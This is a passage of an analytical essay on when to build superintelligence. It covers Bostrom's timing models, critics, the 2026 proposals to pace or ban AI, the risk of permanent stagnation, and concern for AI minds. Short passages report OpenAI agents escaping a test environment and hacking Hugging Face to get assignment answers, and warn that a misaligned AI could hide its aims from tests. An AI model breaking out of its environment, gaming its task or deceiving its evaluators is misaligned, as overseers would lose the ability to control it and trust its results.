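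About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence aligned with human aims could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery, where a patient who refuses the operation avoids the risk of dying in surgery but will still die of heart disease. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe.

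Bostrom had described this trade-off in 2003, and the new paper adds the calculations.

### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it.

- Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. World life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30.
- With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).
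- The launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once.

Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to 33%.

The general version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also allows life to get better:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

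Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Nobody knows whether medicine can stop ageing. Bostrom said in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. The threshold can stay high even if such long lives are unlikely. If a successful launch has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives and otherwise changes nothing, life expectancy after success is 176 years and the threshold is still 77%. With a 1% chance, the threshold is 25%. As with the trillions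 of future people, a small chance of a huge benefit can determine the result of an expected-value calculation.

The model also includes no outcome worse than death. One commenter objects that superintelligence might obey a few powerful people, who could then keep everyone else in servitude with no hope of escape, which a 1,400-year lifespan would make worse.

### How long to wait

Developers could also launch later, after more research has made the system safer. Bostrom's next model compares that extra safety with the deaths that occur during the delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch (one in 40, to match the 40 years of life expectancy) and that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year.

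Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of research improves people's chances by more than a year of ordinary deaths reduces them. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best delay gives the level of risk at which to stop waiting:

launch when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The rate of safety progress, r, is about 0.105 when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The table shows this rate and the delays Bostrom calculates for different starting risks.

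| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when risk is at or below | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

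Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If research achieves almost nothing, people die while they wait and the launch gets no safer. If it works very quickly, a year or two of delay is enough. The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and research makes slow but useful progress.

Take a starting risk of 50% and research that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

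| Delay | Chance that someone alive today survives until the launch | Chance that the launch goes well | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| 30 years | 47% | 98% | 46% |

A delay of 9.4 years gives people alive today the best chance of a very long life, but it leaves a 19% chance of human extinction. Anyone who also cares about later generations would prefer to wait 30 years, which cuts that chance to 2%.

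The two views lead to different answers mainly because they include different harms from waiting. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, considers only threats to humanity as a whole. He guesses that superintelligence would carry a 50% existential risk if it arrived immediately, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. On those figures, delay is worthwhile unless all other existential risks add up to more than about 1% a year, far above Ord's estimates. But if the same figures are used in Bostrom's model, launching at once is best for people alive today, because ordinary deaths would reduce their chance of benefiting by about 1.25 percentage points in the first year, slightly more than the research would add.

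Binder found the same conflict earlier, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people to accept even more.

### Discounting and better lives

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people want from a longer life. The table shows the best delay when the starting risk is 50%. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

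| | Research removes 1% of remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | Now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People discount future years at 3% | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Each extra year of life adds a little less value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years today, while one of 40 years is worth 18. This lowers the risk threshold for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%. Discounting the welfare of future generations, by contrast, strengthens the case for speed.

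If life after the launch is also much better, discounting can favour speed in Bostrom's model too, since impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

The last row allows for the fact that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Bostrom uses a value from health economics that makes double the years worth about 1.67 times as much. This makes people only slightly more cautious. With 10% progress a year, they would still launch when the risk of extinction was about 21%.

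Individuals differ widely from these averages. In the basic model, with a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a delay of about four months, while someone who expects another 60 years should want nearly 13 years. Bostrom adds that sick and poor people have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off would mean launching earlier.

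Bostrom rejects the view that 70 years is a full life and that further years add little. On that view, young people have the most to lose from a failed launch, and the best launch date is later. He argues that better medicine could remove the illness and loneliness that old age now brings. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

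### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research just after AGI becomes possible. Researchers can study only weaker systems until then, but afterwards they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He models a pause between the point when AGI becomes possible and its full deployment.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. During the pause, research removes it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, then 5% and eventually 2%.

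| Risk if AGI launched today | Best pause once AGI is possible |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 4 months |
| 20% | 9 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 2.2 years |
| 95% | 5 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, it falls to about 39% by the time AGI is possible and to 20% after a 1.3-year pause. Waiting longer adds too little safety to make up for the deaths during the delay.

In Bostrom's model, research is most productive during the pause, so it is often better to reach the pause sooner. If developers in this scenario could skip the five years before AGI, people alive today would do best if developers skipped all five and still paused for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would then be about 26% instead of 20%. By Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic, avoiding those six percentage points of risk would justify a delay of roughly 60 million years.

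Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has measured, and he chose the rates of progress only to illustrate the idea. If the burst is smaller than he expects, there is less reason to hurry towards it. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, the Swedish mathematician Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its aims or its intelligence. Tests on the finished system would then be least reliable if it were misaligned, which is the problem they most need to detect.

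Bostrom also models imperfect tests. In this model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time. Developers don't know the starting risk, so they launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it fails. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. He notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

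He also lists ways a pause could do harm. It might come too early to be useful, push development into secret programmes or countries that cooperate less, or turn into a permanent ban. Faster chips could also accumulate in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he acknowledges that current leads are only a few months.

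### Whether wealth alone is worth the risk

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how great a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. Stanford GSB, the business school where he works, describes an example in which rapid growth comes with a 1% chance each year that AI ends the world. Over 40 years, that adds up to a 33% chance of extinction. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, incomes would increase about 45-fold over the same period. US incomes have roughly doubled in the past 40 years.

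Whether that is a good bet depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, Jones finds that people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very large gains. Most economists think extra money loses its value faster. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, even unlimited wealth is worth just twice as much as the first doubling, and hardly any risk of death is worth taking for it. In such cases, Jones puts the acceptable one-off risk at 2% or less, even if AI makes incomes rise without limit in a short time.

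Jones calculates that if AI also halved death rates, even cautious people might accept a risk of about 25%, because they face death either way and care about their total risk of dying.

This supports Bostrom's reasoning but also shows how much it depends on medicine. If superintelligence did not lengthen lives, it would mostly offer people more wealth and comfort, and Jones's cautious consumers would refuse nearly all the risks in Bostrom's tables.

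### The lives lost to delay

Andreessen's claim that any slowing of AI will cause deaths is a simpler version of Bostrom's argument. The deaths Andreessen lists would be just as bad if humanity had only a century left, so the possibility of trillions of future people doesn't strengthen his claim.

Andreessen counts the deaths that delay might cause but not those it might prevent. About 62 million people die each year, so a one-year delay could cause at most that many deaths, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death from the day it arrived. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. A one-year delay would therefore prevent more deaths among them than it caused if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

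Preventing the deaths on Andreessen's list doesn't always require superintelligence either. For example, better driving software could reduce car crashes even if governments restricted the most powerful general systems, as long as they restricted only those.

Bostrom weighs both kinds of death, but his timing model exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, about three times as many as his own figure of 170,000 a day implies. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old.

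The difference matters a lot for short delays. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress a year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months. If 0.8% of people die each year, as they do now, his formula gives about 11 years. The true answer is somewhat lower, because death rates among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, much of the basic model's urgency comes from this simplification.

Bostrom's assumptions also make it more important to prevent deaths today, which counts against premise 5. A child who dies of malaria or in a heatwave next year loses the chance of a 1,400-year life. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of going well, and the child would live to see it, a bednet that saves the child's life protects an expected 700 years of life instead of the usual 60 or 70.

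### Consent and the wish for humanity to continue

Häggström finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A heart patient decides whether to have surgery, but the people who launch superintelligence would decide for everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority. He doubts they would give it, because he thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this.

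A defender of speed could answer that people with cancer haven't consented to a delay either. That is a fair point, since a vote for delay would also seriously harm a minority. But people who voted for a delay could change their minds a year later, while nobody could reverse a launch that killed everyone.

Many people also want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as a good life for their children. Bostrom thinks this makes little difference overall, since a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Häggström replies that this covers only people who are already alive, and that he also cares about generations to come.

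Bostrom's model treats a 20% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 20% of the population. But if 20% of people died, the survivors could raise children and rebuild. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter makes a similar point by imagining that everyone becomes infertile but lives happily until they die. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, yet it harms nobody in a model that counts only the welfare of existing people.

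Bostrom answers that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on comforts for people today, and they leave large debts to later generations. The commenter agrees that governments favour the present but points out that this is very different from not caring whether humanity ends.

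Even slight concern for later generations changes the model's advice. Another commenter rebuilt it and asked what would happen if people were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% progress a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live another 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. If they gave up half their life expectancy, every case in Bostrom's basic table would call for a delay of at least 28 years. (The commenter also found an error in that table. For a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress, it gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

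Bostrom doesn't present the paper as his final view. He says that other factors matter in deciding which date would be best overall, and that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He told critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view that gives some weight to several moral theories. The paper works out what follows from the person-affecting view, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view.

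Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that we should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one that we should hurry if certain assumptions hold. The charge is only partly fair, because Bostrom states his assumptions in the abstract and again at the start of his conclusion. But he calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without limiting the claim to people who share those assumptions, and anyone who hears "swift to harbor" on its own could easily take it as advice to everyone. His calculations show only what would be best for people who want to live as long and as well as possible and don't care whether anyone comes after them.

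## The 2026 dispute over slowing or banning advanced AI

In the second half of 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow AI down, the head of Anthropic proposed rules for doing so, and two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence. These proposals test premise 4 in practice, the claim that too much caution delays or blocks a good future. A few years' delay would do later generations almost no harm by Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic. Caution could harm them far more if it became permanent or left them exposed to other dangers.

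### The employees' statement

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence. The "frontier" is the most capable AI that exists at any given time. Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

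The signatories believe AI companies may be close to automating AI research. Systems that help design their successors could then improve faster than people can learn to understand or control them. Each company and country fears falling behind if it slows down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development.

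The statement wouldn't restrict anything by itself. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who uses a car to explain the difference between a pause and pacing. A pause means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least unless the driver can turn it off.

Several signatories see pacing as a way to get AI's benefits. Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, expects "enormous" benefits, from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos. He thinks that to have them while managing the risks, we must build the tools before we need them. Sutskever adds that pacing must be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

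Sutskever's warning matters for future people because a system that let governments monitor every large AI project in the world would make a permanent slowdown easier to enforce, as well as a temporary one.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was a July incident in which over a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

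His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

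Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak AI of the time. He compares studying it to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models are much more useful to study, and he believes "an extra year or two" of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei also worries about losing the benefits of AI. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. This is a reason to hurry for the sake of people who are ill now or soon will be.

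Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company planned to use it only internally. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. As worded, this rule would let the company use the new model for medical research during the wait, so the main loss would be slower progress towards the next model. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

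Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed the September proposal, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has something to gain if everyone slows down together. Amodei's call for binding laws partly answers this objection, but doesn't settle who should write them.

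Amodei says that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI very small, and he uses this claim to justify continuing to build more powerful systems while asking everyone to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts the claim without arguing for it.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, about ten days before Amodei's first essay. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would:

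- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set safety rules
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere in the world.

The ban is broader than its name suggests. According to the bill's summary, it also covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would include AGI under most definitions and, on a strict reading, perhaps some systems already on sale. It would probably not include a specialised system such as AlphaFold.

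Sanders and Casar defend the bill on grounds of safety and democratic control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Casar says superintelligence could threaten the "security, freedom, and lives of Americans". Sanders objects to letting a handful of technology companies decide humanity's future. Neither says what people might lose if nobody ever built superintelligence.

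When CBS News asked Amodei about the bill in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he said that under a total ban people would never get the medical cures AI could bring, which he found unacceptable. He also said that other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway, and he doubted that a decision never to build it could last.

Those objections apply to different outcomes. If the ban held everywhere, humanity would lose whatever only general AI could provide. If it failed, somebody would build superintelligence, and the danger would be that a dictator controlled it or that its makers took less care. Amodei may still be right that both outcomes are bad, but the more confident he is that the ban would fail, the less he needs to worry that it would cause permanent stagnation and that humanity would never get the cures.

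### When a pause becomes permanent

Permanent stagnation is an existential risk because it would prevent humanity from achieving most of its potential, even if everyone alive at the time had a good life. If people gave up advanced AI for good and, as a result, never learned to cure ageing or settle other planets, they would lose that better future entirely, whereas a hundred-year delay would lose them a hundred years of it.

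Stagnation needn't eliminate the trillions of future people. A humanity that stayed on Earth for a million years would still include about 100 trillion people. Stagnation is a catastrophe comparable to extinction only if the alternative is vastly larger or better, for instance because it includes space settlement.

The number of future people also depends on how many other dangers remain. If natural disasters were the only threat, Ord's estimates would imply a future of about 500,000 years and 50 trillion people. If engineered pandemics, nuclear war and his other non-AI risks continued forever at about 9% per century, humanity could expect only 10 or 11 more centuries, with a little over 100 billion people. A permanent ban on advanced AI would therefore do much more harm to future people if AI were the only way to remove those dangers than if other technology or better government could remove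 them.

A simple calculation compares the danger of stagnation with the danger of AI. Let:

- r₀ be the risk of an AI catastrophe without a pause
- r₁ be the risk after a pause
- q be the chance that the pause never ends.

Treat permanent stagnation as a total loss, and ignore the years lost to a temporary delay. Without a pause, humanity reaches a good future with probability 1 − r₀. With one, the pause must end and AI must then go well, which has a probability of (1 − q)(1 − r₁). The pause helps if:

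(1 − q)(1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

Suppose r₀ is 10% and q is 1%. Then 0.99 × (1 − r₁) must be more than 0.9, so r₁ must be below about 9.1%. The table shows how far the risk must fall in other cases.

| Chance that the pause never ends | Starting risk 1% | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Below 0.9% | Below 9.9% | Below 49.9% |
| 1% | No pause helps | Below 9.1% | Below 49.5% |
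| 5% | No pause helps | Below 5.3% | Below 47.4% |
| 10% | No pause helps | No pause helps | Below 44.4% |

A pause can't help if the chance of it becoming permanent is at least as high as the chance of AI causing a catastrophe, so people who think AI is fairly safe have the most reason to worry about stagnation. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 50% should accept a pause with a 5% chance of lasting forever, even if it lowers that risk by only three percentage points.

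This test is far more demanding than the one based on lost years. By Bostrom's arithmetic, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a millionth of one percentage point. But if the pause has even a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent, it must lower a 10% risk by about 0.1 percentage points, which is 100,000 times as much. If the ten-year pause that Barnett rejects lowered the risk from 10% to 9%, it would be worthwhile for future people only if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 1.1%.

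Other dangers can also weaken the case for a temporary pause. Suppose the world faces a 0.1% risk of some other existential catastrophe each year, and advanced AI would remove this risk immediately. A ten-year pause then adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe. If the pause also carries a 1% chance of permanent stagnation, it must lower the risk from AI from 10% to below 8.2% to be worthwhile, compared with 9.1% if stagnation were the only concern. This calculation probably overstates the danger of pausing, since even a very capable AI would need time to make the world safer and might create new weapons in the meantime.

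The calculation also overstates the harm of stagnation for anyone who thinks a stagnant future would still be fairly good. If that future were half as good as the best alternative, a pause with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would have to lower a 10% risk to below 7.9%, rather than below 5.3%.

Nobody has measured q, but the details of a proposal give some idea of how large q is. Amodei's waiting periods would end automatically unless an agency extended them, so they are very unlikely to stop progress forever. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no fixed end date and could last indefinitely if an agency never finished its rules. The ban on superintelligence is meant to be permanent.

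Even so, a permanent law wouldn't necessarily cause permanent stagnation, because it could be repealed. The United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its constitution and repealed it 13 years later. To stop advanced AI for thousands of years, governments would have to keep a ban in force worldwide through wars, revolutions and changes of opinion. The international agreements in the bill would make this more likely than an American law alone, but I think the chance is still small. A surveillance state that used the ban to entrench its power would be a more plausible cause of permanent stagnation than an elected government that was too cautious about AI.

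Rushing could also lead to stagnation. If a badly tested system killed millions of people, frightened governments might impose a harsher and longer ban than anyone is proposing now. The calculation leaves out this risk by treating a permanent pause as impossible unless AI is paused now.

### Critics who want a longer pause

Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak to reduce the risk much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much the proposals would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

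| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after each new model | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait after each new model | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies keep to the waiting periods throughout the transition. The delays are short partly because a company can continue its research with older models while it waits. Anthropic also delayed training one model by six weeks but continued its other research. In Lifland's model, this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

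In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes a rougher calculation. He supposes that AI is six generations from the point where nobody can stop it, and that progress stops during the waiting periods. Six 14-day waits then add up to a delay of 84 days. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei wants to slow down to 85 km/h, when the only safe option is to "stop the car".

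The two critics disagree about what to do if other developers carry on. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its rivals do. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would restart development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

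Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. American companies' lead over Chinese ones is much shorter than that, so he doubts a domestic slowdown could be enough.

A longer pause gives researchers more time to reduce the risk from AI, but it also gives people more time to make the pause permanent. Suppose the risk starts at 10%, research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and the pause has a fixed chance each year of becoming permanent.

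| Chance each year that the pause becomes permanent | Best length of pause | Risk from AI when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22 years | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 7.5 years | 4.5% |
| 1% | 1.3 years | 8.7% |

If the chance were above about 1.2% a year, even a short pause would do more harm than good. I chose these rates only to show the trade-off, but they help explain how two people who care equally about future generations can disagree about whether to wait one year or 20. Both should want a pause that is easy to end, because that kind of pause can safely last longer.

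Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely. Such a rule could last indefinitely if nobody agreed on how much confidence was enough. It would be less likely to cause stagnation if governments had to review it and vote on renewing it every few years. Regular reviews would also help answer Amodei's objection that stopping means giving up the cures, since people could restart the work once they had better evidence that it was safe.

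### Surviving and flourishing

The break-even calculation treats every future in which AI goes well as equally good. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that even if we survive, most of the future's possible value is still undecided. He distinguishes surviving, which means avoiding extinction or a similar catastrophe this century, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if we survive.

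He illustrates the difference with figures close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but the future after that will be only 10% as good as the best we could realistically achieve. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

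MacAskill argues that we might expect a future only a tenth as good as it could be because a world could be wonderful by our standards and still have serious moral faults that nobody notices. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the search for a near-best future to sailing to a remote island. If the island is small, a ship can avoid sinking and still never find it.

MacAskill says only that improving the future and preventing a catastrophe have roughly similar priority, and he thinks improving the future may be harder. The 36-fold difference shows how much there is to gain, not how much a given effort would achieve. He also warns against settling on a particular vision of utopia, and wants us instead to reach what he calls viatopia, a society with very little existential risk that keeps many options open and makes its big decisions carefully.

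Building superintelligence early would bring the future forward by a few years, but it might leave people less time to decide who controls it, what rights AI systems should have and how to govern space. Bad decisions on those questions could last a very long time. MacAskill lists slowing the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, as one way to keep our options open.

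With flourishing included, the condition for a worthwhile pause becomes:

(1 − q)(1 − r₁) × F₁ > (1 − r₀) × F₀

Here F₀ is how good the future will be if we survive without a pause, and F₁ is how good it will be if we survive after one. Suppose the risk from AI is 10% with or without a pause, and the pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. By the earlier test, the pause would do only harm. But if the extra time improved the future from 10% of its potential (F₀) to 11% (F₁), the expected value would rise from 9% to about 9.4%, and the pause would be worthwhile.

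The same reasoning can count against a pause. If a pause let an authoritarian government take the lead and reduced the quality of the future from 10% to 9% of its potential, even removing a 10% risk of catastrophe would only offset the loss. This strengthens Amodei's objection that authoritarian states would get the technology first, because it explains why their control of it would matter to later generations. Whether a slowdown helps future people therefore depends on both how much safer AI becomes and who makes decisions during it.

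Permanent stagnation is also a failure to flourish, since humanity survives but never comes close to its potential. MacAskill's argument counts against any arrangement that later generations can't change, whether it is a permanent ban on AI or a hurried launch that gives a few people lasting control. It also supports explicitly temporary commitments, which he lists as another way to keep options open.

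### Counting happy AI minds

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, thinks that concern for enormous future populations is dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) worries mainly about utilitarians at AI companies. Utilitarians hold that we should create as much wellbeing as possible, whoever experiences it. On this view, if AI systems could be happy and could vastly outnumber us, their wellbeing might outweigh the survival of everyone alive today.

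Hendrycks fears that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction if human control seemed to prevent a much larger total of wellbeing, though he doesn't claim that they want people to die out. For example, if the public voted to limit the power of AI systems permanently, a utilitarian employee who regarded this as a terrible loss for future AI minds might release a system capable of taking control from humans.

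In the break-even calculation, whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on whether someone values humanity's survival or only total wellbeing. Suppose there is a 10% risk that AI kills everyone, and in half of those cases the AI systems that replace us live happily. Someone who values humanity's survival counts the full 10% as catastrophe, while someone who values only total wellbeing may count just 5%, because they regard the other half of those outcomes as good. If a pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent, it can still be worthwhile for the person who values survival if it lowers the risk below 5.3%. It isn't worthwhile for the person who values only total wellbeing, however much safer it makes humanity.

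Hendrycks has only limited evidence that people in the industry think this way. He quotes an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, but this is one person's impression rather than a survey result. He also lists friendships and marriages between AI company staff and leading effective altruists, but these don't show how anyone would choose between human survival and happy machines.

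Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum reply in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* that effective altruists are, if anything, almost obsessively worried about extinction. One says that utilitarians may doubt that AI systems can be happy, or fear that they will suffer. Another says that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't try to maximise anybody's wellbeing, so even someone who wants a universe full of happy AI would first have to solve the alignment problem. The second point is a good reply to anyone who wants to hurry for the sake of digital minds. But the conflict Hendrycks describes remains, and it would become more serious if researchers learned to build AI that reliably cared about wellbeing in general but not about keeping humans alive.

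Hendrycks suggests a theory he calls Eigenism, in which people should give more moral weight to those they are closely connected with. Under this theory, parents would care more about their own child than about a stranger, and humanity could be kind to AI systems without agreeing to let them replace it. One forum commenter objects that the same principle might justify caring less about people of another sex or nationality. Hendrycks denies that Eigenism supports racism, but the commenter notes that an example in the Eigenism paper gives a family dog about 75% as much moral weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

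We can reject the gamble without Eigenism. Greaves and MacAskill exclude choices that break serious moral constraints, and knowingly risking eight billion lives without consent would break one. Hendrycks goes further and suggests that the government should eventually block utilitarian influence within AI companies. That would punish people for a moral theory that many of them would never use to justify extinction. A law against giving any AI system the power to override human control would address the danger more directly, and it would apply regardless of the offender's beliefs.

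## An experiment on whether distant risks distract from present ones

As well as objecting on moral grounds, many critics of longtermism make the factual claim that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention and money away from harm happening now. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we should move resources towards the far future. The critics claim that this is already happening, and we can check whether it is.

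Concern about distant risks could distract from present ones, because nobody can attend to everything. A minister who spends the afternoon on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software. But one worry can also lead to another. A driver who hears that her brakes are faulty may get the tyres checked too.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the best-known test. It consisted of three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

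| | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February 2024 | 3,000 in the United States |
| Study 2 | May 2024 | 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain |
| Study 3 | June 2024 | 4,800 in the United States |

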